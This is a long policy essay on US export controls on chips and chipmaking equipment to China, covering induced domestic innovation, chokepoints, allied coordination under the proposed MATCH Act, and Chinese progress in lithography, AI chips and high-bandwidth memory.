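American firms' loss of research money does not by itself justify a narrower control, because Washington could replace the money. Writers in Lawfare propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. It is harder to use a subsidy to offset the customers Chinese firms gain, because paying Nvidia doesn't take customers away from Huawei.

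### Older products as a training ground

Foreign firms may still lose the market for older products when a control exempts them. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied an estimated 9.6% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, and almost all of what they supplied was for older manufacturing processes. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese machines had become more competitive with foreign ones for this work. Most of the Chinese toolmakers' gains since 2023 seem to have come in the same part of the market, where the United States still allowed its own firms to sell.

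Chinese fabs had reasons to buy domestic machines before they were forced to. In early 2024, almost all the leading fabs were already working with Chinese toolmakers, even where they could still get Western machines, because they feared later controls. American Affairs describes a plan that would begin with production lines at 40 nanometres, move to 28, and eventually reach 7. In effect, Chinese toolmakers could prepare to supply the restricted lines by gaining experience on those still open to Western suppliers.

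Chinese chipmakers also learn from the makers of the foreign machines that remain on sale. These companies train their customers, help install the machines, and solve problems on the production line. Before October 2022 this support sometimes included contract research on advanced processes, and support for older production lines was still legal in November 2024, according to Allen. Some machines work for both old and new processes, so a fab may be able to use one bought for older chips to make advanced ones.

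This weakens the case for a narrow control but doesn't justify a broad one. If the United States also banned older machines, Chinese fabs would lose good equipment and training, but Chinese toolmakers would gain customers for the tools they make best. Chinese toolmakers' market share grew despite foreign competition, but it might have grown faster without it.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

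A performance limit gives sellers a reason to design products just below it. After the October 2022 rules restricted its best chips, Nvidia modified them for China, and the rules of October 2023 covered the modified versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. In April 2025 US officials decided that the H20 was also too capable, because it was well suited to inference (running finished AI models), which had become a larger part of AI computing. They told Nvidia that it would need export licences, which they would normally refuse.

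Replacement chips of this kind help to limit induced innovation, since a customer who buys one from Nvidia doesn't need one from Huawei. But officials see them as gaps in the control. When officials close a gap by widening the control, domestic firms gain customers who had been satisfied with the replacement, and Nvidia loses the money it spent on the redesign.

A Wilson Center paper warns that controls may also expand because some chokepoints may turn out to be "mirages", where the buyer can find another route to the same result. If Chinese firms innovate around a restriction, American officials may restrict the new route too, and end up with controls that are both broader and less effective.

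ITIF's fixed wait would remove the reason to design a weaker chip, since Chinese customers could eventually buy the standard one. But a company on the list of banned buyers could try to buy through one that isn't, as Huawei reportedly did when it used shell companies to order chips from TSMC. Officials would then have a reason to add more companies to the list.

### The argument against half measures

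Allen argues that half measures bring few of the benefits of strict controls but nearly all of the drawbacks, including Chinese investment in substitutes, sales that American firms lose to firms in third countries, and production that they move abroad. If this is right, narrowing the controls does little to limit induced innovation, because Chinese firms respond more to Washington's willingness to cut them off than to how much it has cut off so far.

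YMTC's early start fits this view, and so do the fabs that tested Chinese machines while Western ones were still on sale. There is also good evidence that American toolmakers moved production abroad. In 2016, their sales to China were 1.1 times US exports of such equipment to China. That ratio reached 1.5 in 2020, then rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024. Industry sources attributed much of the original shift to controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States.

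The evidence is weaker for "nearly all" of the Chinese investment. Allen distinguishes between wanting to replace foreign machines and being able to, which depends partly on revenue. A partial control can leave much of that revenue with foreign firms, as happened when European and Japanese toolmakers sold more to China after Washington restricted American ones.

Allen and Triolo disagree about what Chinese companies would have done without the controls. Allen treats China's 2015 targets for replacing foreign equipment as evidence of a firm commitment. In American Affairs, Triolo calls the targets wildly unrealistic and reports that Chinese chip companies largely ignored them until the controls changed their minds. If Allen is right, Washington gains little by narrowing a control, because the substitution will happen anyway. It would gain more if Triolo is right, though perhaps less than in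 2021, since companies that have learned to fear a cut-off may still fear one after the rules are relaxed. The weak demand for domestic chips before 2018 supports Triolo's account of what companies wanted, while YMTC's campaign supports Allen's view by showing how little it took to change their minds.

Yoon and colleagues model the choice between strict and lax controls as a game between governments and firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, in their model, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. The best controls lie in between, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that firms can bear. This is a reason to doubt that stricter is always better, but it does not show where American policy stands between the extremes. It is also hard to reconcile with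 Allen's argument, under which a moderately strict control could be the worst choice.

### Controls on companies and on countries

Before October 2022 the United States mostly restricted named Chinese companies. The October rules applied to the whole country, which *Export Controls Beyond Security* describes as a move to "ecosystem-wide denial". The two types of control are narrow in different ways. An Entity List designation affects one buyer but can cover almost everything that buyer wants, including ordinary goods that suppliers can sell to other Chinese customers without a licence. A country-wide rule affects every Chinese buyer but covers only the products it specifies.

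A listing therefore pushes one company towards domestic suppliers for many products at once. A large, technically skilled company can be a very useful customer for those suppliers. Since the United States cut it off, Huawei has worked closely with SMIC's most advanced fab and invested in companies across the chip supply chain, according to American Affairs. A small supplier to Huawei gains a buyer that can test its products, help pay for them and place large orders. The country-wide rules on AI chips instead gave Huawei and other Chinese chip designers a chance to sell to internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had no comparable need to replace the rest of their foreign technology.

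Listing a Chinese company also affects unlisted ones. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American firms whose Chinese customers the US government had listed. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, including unlisted ones, and less likely to take on new customers in China, probably because they feared an unlisted customer might pass their goods to a listed one. The listed companies formed relationships with new Chinese suppliers and bought more from their existing non-American suppliers.

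Cautious sellers can make a narrow control much wider in practice than its text, as they also did with the 2007 military rule that Liu and colleagues studied. In the invented example, suppose the listed companies normally spend $3 billion on AI chips. If cautious American sellers also drop unlisted customers who spend another $1 billion, the closed market grows to $4 billion, and the Chinese firm's expected profit just exceeds its research cost. This is a problem for ITIF's proposal, which depends on lists of companies. Clear guidance on which customers are safe to sell to might reduce this problem.

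The wider effect also hurt American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% when the government listed their customers, a total loss of $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also declined, and they did not find replacement customers in the United States or elsewhere within three years.

### When a wider control helps domestic firms

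A wider control helps a domestic firm if it adds products the firm sells, but hurts the firm if it adds products the firm needs to buy. If Washington adds less powerful AI chips to a ban on the best ones, Huawei gains customers for chips that are easier to make, and can use the money for its next design. If Washington adds the design software or high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs for its own chips, Huawei's research is more likely to fail and its chips are harder to produce.

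The memory controls had both effects. YMTC, which makes flash memory, and CXMT, which makes DRAM, lost access to foreign machines for their most advanced products, which made it harder for them to catch up with Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese toolmakers gained two large customers. The effects can also combine, as they do for high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted two years later. That restriction gives CXMT a reason to develop such memory, but the earlier equipment controls make the memory harder to manufacture.

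The more of the market a ban closes, the more other controls must reduce a domestic firm's chance of success to deter it from investing. In the example, when the ban closes $5 billion of the market, the firm gives up if those controls cut its chance of success from 50% to about 41%. Under the full ban, they must cut it to about 22%. A government that wants to ban a wide range of finished chips without encouraging a competitor to invest therefore needs very effective controls on the inputs the competitor must buy. If the government's allies keep selling those inputs, or firms in the targeted country can already make them, the wider ban mainly adds to the competitor's sales.

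## Should a control fall on chips, on chipmaking machines or on the machines' parts?

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, an early plan for American policy, Khan and Flynn (2020) recommended that the United States and its allies stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips but keep selling it the chips themselves. The plan aimed to deny Chinese fabs the equipment they needed while keeping them in competition with imported chips.

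### Deny the machines, sell the chips

Chipmaking machines account for as much as 80% of the cost of a fab. In 2020, firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90% of the world market for these machines, and China made about 2%. The three governments acting together could therefore keep China from equipping an advanced fab. Khan and Flynn gave priority to lithography machines, since only ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon sold ones that could mass-produce chips at 90 nanometres or finer. Governments already required export licences for lithography machines able to print at 45 nanometres or finer, but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted governments to stop granting these licences, and to presume refusal for the other kinds of machine that the three countries dominated.

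Chinese fabs would keep the machines they had already imported. These would gradually wear out, and the fabs that used them to make chips at 45 nanometres or below might have to close. In Khan and Flynn's projection, China's share of the world's fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if capacity is weighted by the quality of the chips. The weighted share falls by a much larger proportion because the fabs at risk made up less than a third of China's capacity but produced nearly all of its better chips. The projection has no date, and it assumes that China can't keep the old machines running indefinitely or build replacements.

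Chinese companies could meanwhile import chips for peaceful commercial use, but not for the military or state surveillance. Khan and Flynn wanted these sales to continue to avoid import substitution, since a company that can't buy a foreign chip will look for a Chinese fab to make one. An advanced fab must sell many chips to recover its cost. By 2019, 94 companies could make chips at 180 nanometres or below, or planned to, but only three could do so at 5 nanometres. A Chinese chipmaker competing with TSMC and Samsung for customers would struggle to join those three. SMIC was already receiving subsidies worth over 40% of its revenue, compared with 1–3% for the leading chipmakers.

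The plan would therefore deprive Chinese fabs of both machines and customers. It depends on Chinese buyers preferring imported chips for as long as they can get them, a question for a later section. Khan added in 2021 that if the controls on machines failed, the allies could restrict the software that Chinese companies use to design chips. Chinese fabs would then also lose some business, because they rely on Chinese designers for orders.

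Khan and Flynn expected Western toolmakers to lose little revenue in the long run. Global demand for chips does not depend on where they are made, so fabs in Taiwan or South Korea would buy the machines that Chinese fabs could not. That revenue matters for innovation because toolmakers use it to fund research. But Chinese subsidies had inflated toolmakers' sales. By late 2018 China was importing more American equipment than Taiwan was, even though Taiwan had more fab capacity, and some of that extra spending would not have moved elsewhere.

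### What Washington did instead

The October 2022 rules restricted chipmaking machines and the best AI chips at the same time. The restriction on chips sent customers to Huawei, an outcome Khan and Flynn had wanted to avoid. The restriction on machines was looser than their plan, with a threshold of 16/14 nanometres for logic chips instead of 45.

ASML also still sells China some immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the silicon. Khan listed these among the machines it was most important to ban. Chinese fabs have therefore kept the capacity they would have lost under the 2020 projection, and SMIC has advanced from 14 to 7 nanometres.

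Khan and Flynn forecast that the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines would keep Chinese fabs from getting beyond 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future, and CSIS's account of the industry suggests that it has.

Khan and Flynn called China's prospects of building a complete chip-equipment industry bleak, partly because its national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials by 2017. State support then grew, and Chinese firms won a share of the market for etching and deposition tools. The industry is still incomplete, as they predicted, but the gap is now mostly in lithography.

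### Orders that fabs can't fill

In the earlier hypothetical example, a ban on foreign AI chips brings a Chinese firm $6 billion worth of orders, but its fabs can make only $1 billion worth of chips, the limit called K in the model. If another ban brought $2 billion more in orders, output would stay at $1 billion. Real fabs could make slightly more AI chips by switching production from phone chips, or by using a process that ruins many chips if customers will pay more for the good ones. But they would still need lithography machines to print the chips' patterns, however many orders they had.

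At a 30% margin, each extra $1 billion of capacity to fill the outstanding orders would earn the chip firm $0.3 billion a year, and enough to fill them all would earn it $1.5 billion. The firm or its fab could offer part of that money to a Chinese toolmaker that promised more machines. A ban on chips can therefore lead firms to fund research into machines that would raise chip output later, even if it barely raises output this year.

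The toolmaker's decision has the same form as the chip firm's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese fabs spend $4 billion a year on one kind of machine, and that a Chinese toolmaker could develop a version of it for $0.2 billion a year and sell it at a 30% margin. With foreign parts, it has a 50% chance of success. Without them, it must also develop the parts or find Chinese substitutes, and its chance falls to 20%.

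| What China can't buy | Chance of success | Sales the toolmaker can win | Expected profit before research cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $0.4 billion | $0.06 billion | Stays out |
| American machines only | 50% | $0.8 billion | $0.12 billion | Stays out |
| All foreign machines | 50% | $2.4 billion | $0.36 billion | Invests |
| All foreign machines and parts | 20% | $2.4 billion | $0.144 billion | Stays out |
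| All foreign machines, parts and AI chips | 20% | $4.8 billion | $0.288 billion | Invests |

A complete ban on machines creates a protected market for the toolmaker, and a ban on parts makes that market too hard to serve. The last row assumes that a chip ban leads fabs to double their spending on machines to fill the new orders. The toolmaker then invests even with a 20% chance of success. This is an argument for Khan and Flynn's combination, because continued chip sales limit how much Chinese fabs can pay for a Chinese-made machine.

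Subsidies could also easily offset the financial effect of a ban on parts. In the fourth row, the toolmaker is only $56 million a year short of covering its research, a small sum beside China's chip subsidies. But a subsidy can't supply the parts. A toolmaker that completes a design must still find lenses and light sources for every machine it builds, so it has its own version of K.

### One layer further down

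Chinese toolmakers could buy American parts and hire American experts until October 2022, when Washington began to withdraw that help.

European and Japanese parts are a remaining gap. A bill now before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would try to close it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) declares that Chinese toolmakers should not "utilize or benefit from United States' or allied technology or components." It tells officials to consider the following parts as possible chokepoints:

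- electrostatic chucks, which hold a disc of silicon still by electric charge
- certain radio-frequency generators, and the matching networks that feed their power steadily into an etching or deposition chamber
- light sources, lasers and optics for lithography.

Banning a part creates a protected market for Chinese makers of that part, as banning a machine did for Chinese toolmakers. How much this matters depends largely on how many parts they could sell. A light source developed only for the handful of DUV lithography machines planned in China would have very few customers, so a ban on selling light sources to Chinese toolmakers gives companies little reason to develop one.

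The fabs' existing ASML machines are a much bigger market for parts than new Chinese machines, because they need regular replacements. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* gives the example of the excimer laser, the light source in a DUV machine. When it wears out, ASML's engineers replace it, usually with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. If those companies had to stop supplying the fabs, a Chinese firm such as Beijing RSLaser could take over. It would gain regular orders from every affected fab, and the experience would also help it to supply lasers for Chinese lithography machines. A ban on spare parts therefore probably induces more research than a ban on the same parts for new Chinese machines.

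A ban on spare parts and repairs also does damage far sooner, because it can cut a fab's existing output, whereas most equipment controls stop a fab from growing. ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without this support. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay in the country, where fabs could hire them at higher pay. Fabs would have more trouble getting parts, though unauthorised suppliers sometimes get hold of a design and sell copies.

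### How long does a chokepoint last?

Ansgar Baums's essay *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024) traces the chokepoint strategy to Khan and Flynn and argues that American officials adopted it without testing it. According to Baums, few people in the industry believe any company can stay irreplaceable for long, because engineers can usually reach the same result in more than one way. Cutting off access speeds up the search for alternatives, because fabs that had ignored China's struggling toolmakers start to work with them.

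This was a good forecast for some machines. Chinese etching and deposition tools are now at or near the standard that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk, though they may be slower and China can't yet make enough of them to replace all its foreign ones. In lithography the forecast is still unproven. China hasn't matched ASML's EUV machines in the seven years since the Dutch refusal, but it still might, since ASML itself needed far longer to develop them. Even a temporary chokepoint can be worth using, depending on how long it lasts. If denial gains the United States ten years in lithography but only three in etching, it could be sensible for lithography and wasteful for etching.

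The political scientist Mark Dallas objects to treating the supply chain as a line in which stopping one step stops every later one. For example, a fab without EUV can print fine patterns on a DUV machine by exposing each layer several times, with extra etching and deposition steps in between. This is slow and wastes chips, but SMIC reached 7 nanometres without EUV. Denying a fab EUV machines therefore increases demand for etching and deposition tools, the machines that Chinese firms are best at making.

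In Kyungtae Park's 2021 model, a sanction on a chokepoint draws new firms into the market. The toolmaker in the table responds the same way when foreign machines disappear, as did China's real toolmakers. But firms need a reasonable chance of success as well as customers to enter. Customers for a Chinese EUV machine have been waiting since 2019, and no company has yet been able to supply them.

### Which limit matters most in late 2026?

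Chinese AI chips seem to be scarce because Chinese fabs can't make enough of them, rather than because of weak demand. If weak demand were the cause, output should have jumped when American sellers lost most of the Chinese market. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Yet IAPS expected China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies. Huawei's reported orders from TSMC through shell companies also suggest that it had customers for more chips than Chinese fabs could make.

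For AI chips, production seems to be the tighter limit, and lithography is probably the hardest part of production to replace. ChinaTalk suggests that losing ASML's machines could stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years. High-bandwidth memory may be another bottleneck, since Chinese firms also find it hard to make.

Fabs for older chips, by contrast, can still buy most of the foreign machines they need, so their output depends more on customers and capital than on controls. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese demand for equipment remained strong and that fab construction would support it in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That construction suggests existing fabs are in use, because owners have less reason to build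 when their fabs stand idle, but subsidies and stockpiling can keep construction going even then.

Tighter limits on lithography machines or their parts would therefore hold back China's AI chip production where it is already weakest, while tighter limits on etching and deposition tools would now mostly move orders to Chinese firms that are almost ready to fill them.

### Why the allies have to join

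If only the United States bans a product that its allies also sell, Chinese fabs buy it from the allies, as they did after the American chip controls. The ban then reduces American firms' sales without denying China much. In the invented example, the Chinese toolmaker remains unwilling to invest if the ban covers American machines alone, but only because its customers can still get good foreign machines.

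The same gap exists in maintenance. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even when the fab can no longer buy the same machine new. ChinaTalk reports that servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income. American firms lose this income and consider the rules unfair, while the fabs still get repairs.

Khan advised the United States against acting alone where other suppliers exist. He and Flynn wanted it to win over allies with joint research funding, which would also compensate toolmakers for lost sales. The foreign direct product rule is a more forceful option. Under it, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Because ASML and Tokyo Electron use American parts and software, the United States could forbid their sales to China on its own.

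Using that power might weaken it. The Stimson Center essay warns that the controls encourage companies in third countries to remove Western technology from products they sell to China. ASML and Tokyo Electron could respond by replacing the American parts in their machines. The controls would then have induced innovation in allied countries, and Washington would have less influence over the next generation of machines.

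### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, would write this pressure on allies into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a counterpart bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). ChinaTalk describes the two bills as nearly identical in substance, with the Senate version putting more weight on incentives for allies.

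The bill has changed several times. As introduced, it would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies for restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House committee's substitute text of 20 April relies on a review. Within 90 days of the Act's passage, and every year after that, officials would list the machines and parts that are chokepoints and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The United States would ask its allies to stop selling the listed machines anywhere in China, to refuse sales to the listed fabs by default, and to require licences for servicing there.

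Allies that did not comply would face American rules with the same effect. These could cover foreign goods with any controlled American content, however little. The substitute gave allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, though more recent accounts, including EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), give the deadline as 150 days. Under the substitute, the Act would expire after five years.

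The proposed rules on servicing have become less strict. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) called for allies to refuse licences for servicing at restricted fabs. According to Faisal, the version under discussion in December would let ASML service restricted machines with American permission. How often officials granted that permission would determine how much the rule reduced Chinese output and how much business it brought to firms like RSLaser.

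Under the April substitute, officials deciding what counts as a chokepoint would have to ask whether China already makes a comparable machine in high volume. If it does, the machine should drop off the list, and foreign toolmakers could then return to compete with the Chinese firm that had caught up. A firm that expected this would have less to gain from catching up, though Beijing could protect it by telling fabs to keep buying Chinese machines. The test would also stop Washington from banning machines that China no longer needs to import. Etching and deposition tools might be among the first to qualify for removal.

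European governments object to the Act's reach more than to its aim. The Dutch government told Politico that this reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. At the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed." Two days later, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*).

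ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the Act would speed up China's work on competing machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a strong interest in saying so. The model supports the direction of Dassen's claim, because Chinese fabs that lose immersion DUV machines will pay more for Chinese ones. It gives less support to the idea that the fabs will get Chinese machines soon, since the Act would also make the parts harder to buy.

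The United States also tried to compel allies in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the comparison is imperfect because the Dutch and Japanese have negotiated over chip controls for years and have already accepted some use of the foreign direct product rule. European governments also considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the Act mainly threatens the revenue of particular companies.

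Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that persuasion has been tried long enough. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. It would if the allies complied, or if Washington were willing to punish ASML when they didn't. If Washington threatened the allies and then backed down, Chinese fabs would have another reason to distrust foreign suppliers but would continue to buy from them.

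In July lawmakers began moving the MATCH Act and two other chip-export bills into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed before adding them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not voted on this one as of 5 December 2026.

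One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. Congress would then be restricting both machines and the best chips, as the October 2022 rules did, despite Khan and Flynn's advice to keep the chips on sale. The bill may change little for Huawei at first, because Chinese companies already can't buy Blackwell chips openly. But it also targets Chinese companies that rent such chips in overseas data centres, and some of them would have to look for chips at home.

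## Is it better to act before a domestic industry has formed?

The argument for controlling a technology early is that a market protected from foreign competition may not be worth enough to attract a new firm. Such a firm has no design to improve, few experienced engineers and no customers willing to test its prototypes. The same market can easily be profitable for a firm that has already done much of the development.

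In the earlier invented example, a full ban on foreign AI chips gives a Chinese firm an expected profit of $0.9 billion a year before research costs. The firm invests because its research costs only $0.4 billion a year. Suppose this is the cost for a firm with years of experience, much of it gained with foreign parts, training and advice, and that a beginner would have to spend $1.2 billion a year.

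| Case | Expected profit before research cost | Beginner (F = $1.2 billion) | Experienced firm (F = $0.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | $0.075 billion | Stays out | Stays out |
| Full ban | $0.9 billion | Stays out | Invests |

If the beginner had the same 50% chance of success as the experienced firm, it would have to sell $8 billion worth of chips a year, or 80% of the market, to break even. If its chance were 25%, it would lose money even with the whole market.

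Subsidies could cover the beginner's shortfall of $0.3 billion a year. Early export controls therefore work better when the beginner also lacks things that money can't readily buy, such as foreign machines to study and people who have built such machines.

Firms can acquire these things while foreign products still hold most of the market. Neither firm in the table would develop the chip under open trade, but real firms still learn by making simpler products, spending state money and taking advice from foreign suppliers. If a ban comes after several years of this, the firms it affects already have experience.

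### The infant-industry reply

Alexander Hamilton and, later, the German economist Friedrich List argued that a country should shelter new industries from foreign competition until they had learned enough to survive it. An American ban on exports to China shelters Chinese firms much as a Chinese tariff would, and an earlier ban gives them more time to learn.

A small change to the example shows how this could work. Suppose the beginner can first develop a crude chip for $0.3 billion a year, with an 80% chance of success. Nobody would buy it while Nvidia's chips were on sale, but under a ban it might win 15% of the market. At the usual 30% margin, the expected profit before development costs is $0.36 billion a year, which exceeds the $0.3 billion cost, so the firm goes ahead. If the experience then cuts the remaining cost of a good chip from $1.2 billion to $0.4 billion, the firm develops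 that one too. The early ban has brought in a firm that could not have afforded to start with the good chip.

An early ban should do less to help a domestic industry when crude versions of the product are worthless, because customers won't buy them. A fab has no use for a lithography machine that can't print working chips. But a slow AI chip still runs AI models, and a factory that ruins most of its memory chips can sell the rest.

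### From ZTE to October 2022

The American ban on sales to ZTE in April 2018 alarmed China's leaders and companies. Xi Jinping and others described it as a turning point that justified a hard push for self-reliance, according to Gregory Allen's study for CSIS. In the following years, Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the semiconductor industry.

Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally still supply and advise China's toolmakers and fabs. Even after the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, the restrictions targeted equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, so SMIC could keep buying the many machines that work for several generations of chip.

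In Allen's view, this combination of eager customers and continued foreign help benefited China's toolmakers. In the model's terms, Washington raised the market share a Chinese firm could hope to win, and foreign suppliers kept lowering the cost of research.

SMIC's progress fits this account. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. One source cited in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* attributes the chip to SMIC's access to foreign equipment, including ASML's DUV machines and American tools, rather than to Chinese invention. The 2020 listing had given SMIC a strong reason to find Chinese suppliers but had not stopped it from equipping its fabs with foreign machines.

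Allen calls this reading plausible but unproven, since the slower growth of the toolmakers' research spending after 2021 has other possible explanations. A better test would compare toolmakers that relied heavily on American parts with those that didn't. If this reading is right, research spending growth should have slowed more in the first group after October 2022.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

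The clearest case of early control is EUV lithography. In July 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled the licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC. No Chinese company made such a machine, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Chinese fabs had no EUV production lines where engineers could learn, and ASML had no existing EUV business in China to lose.

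China began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad in the same year, offering signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). According to Reuters, the team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, and the machine fills nearly an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light, but James reported in August 2026 that it had not made any chips. The team has struggled most to match the optics that Zeiss makes for ASML.

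Beijing wants its EUV prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Both forecasts could be right, because a prototype that prints a few working chips is still far from a machine that a fab would buy. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China should need less time, since it has hired people who already know how ASML did it.

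A second Chinese project is also at an early stage. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that Beijing might be publicising such prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

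The infant-industry argument is weak here. Chinese developers have had no foreign competition in EUV machines for seven years, but they have earned no income from them because they have had no machine to sell, and state support has kept their work going.

Chinese firms have got further with older DUV machines, which they could buy from ASML for years and often still can, than with EUV machines. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). These machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts warned that making a handful of machines is different from making ones reliable enough for mass production. Still, Chinese fabs are about to receive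 a domestic DUV machine, while nobody has yet made a chip with a Chinese EUV machine.

Access to ASML's products seems to have helped China's lithography efforts. Reuters reports that about 100 recent graduates are taking apart and reassembling components from both DUV and EUV lithography machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses that are sold only to ASML. The lenses presumably came from ASML's machines or its supply chain.

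Allen makes a similar point with an extreme example. If the United States offered to sell China its nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them as fast as it could and keep funding its own. Foreign products take sales from domestic firms but also give them something to copy. Early denial prevents both effects, and for a machine as complicated as a lithography tool, having nothing to copy may hurt domestic firms more than the extra sales help them.

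### AI chips

Huawei had launched its Ascend 910 chip in 2019, before the country-wide controls on AI chips began in October 2022. Like the experienced firm in the table, it had already paid for much of the research that a new firm would still have had to fund. The ban also brought it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Four years later Huawei had several Chinese competitors. By September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had all raised the prices of their current and next AI chips by 20–50%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Expensive memory was one reason, but customers who could easily get Nvidia's best chips would probably not have accepted such increases for weaker ones. So in late 2026 China's AI chips have willing buyers, though they are still inferior to American ones and very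 scarce.

The 2022 ban can't have started Huawei's research, which was already years old. It may have sped up that research and helped Huawei's smaller rivals, but Huawei also had reason to continue because Washington had cut it off from American technology three years earlier.

After the ban, Washington repeated the pattern that Allen sees in 2018 to 2022. It had created customers for Chinese AI chips, but for another two years it let Chinese firms buy the foreign memory those chips needed. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China bought about 30% of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory. Much of it went into Huawei's Ascend chips. Welch and Schneider compare this approach to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which they think suits China. A Chinese firm can concentrate on replacing one missing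 component while still buying the others.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips. Patel estimates that it accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of a chip such as Nvidia's H100. The United States restricted HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024, and the rule in the Federal Register (2024) gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, listed "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem" among the aims of the package.

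Part of that ecosystem had already formed. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had spent a year building HBM production capacity with American machines that the controls still allowed it to buy, according to Evertiq's *Could CXMT become China's first HBM producer?*. Patel thought its HBM subsidiary was about a year from production. In the same discussion, Allen thought Chinese companies might be mass-producing HBM2, a version first sold in 2017, within a year. CXMT had begun work on HBM3E, a much newer version, as early as 2024.

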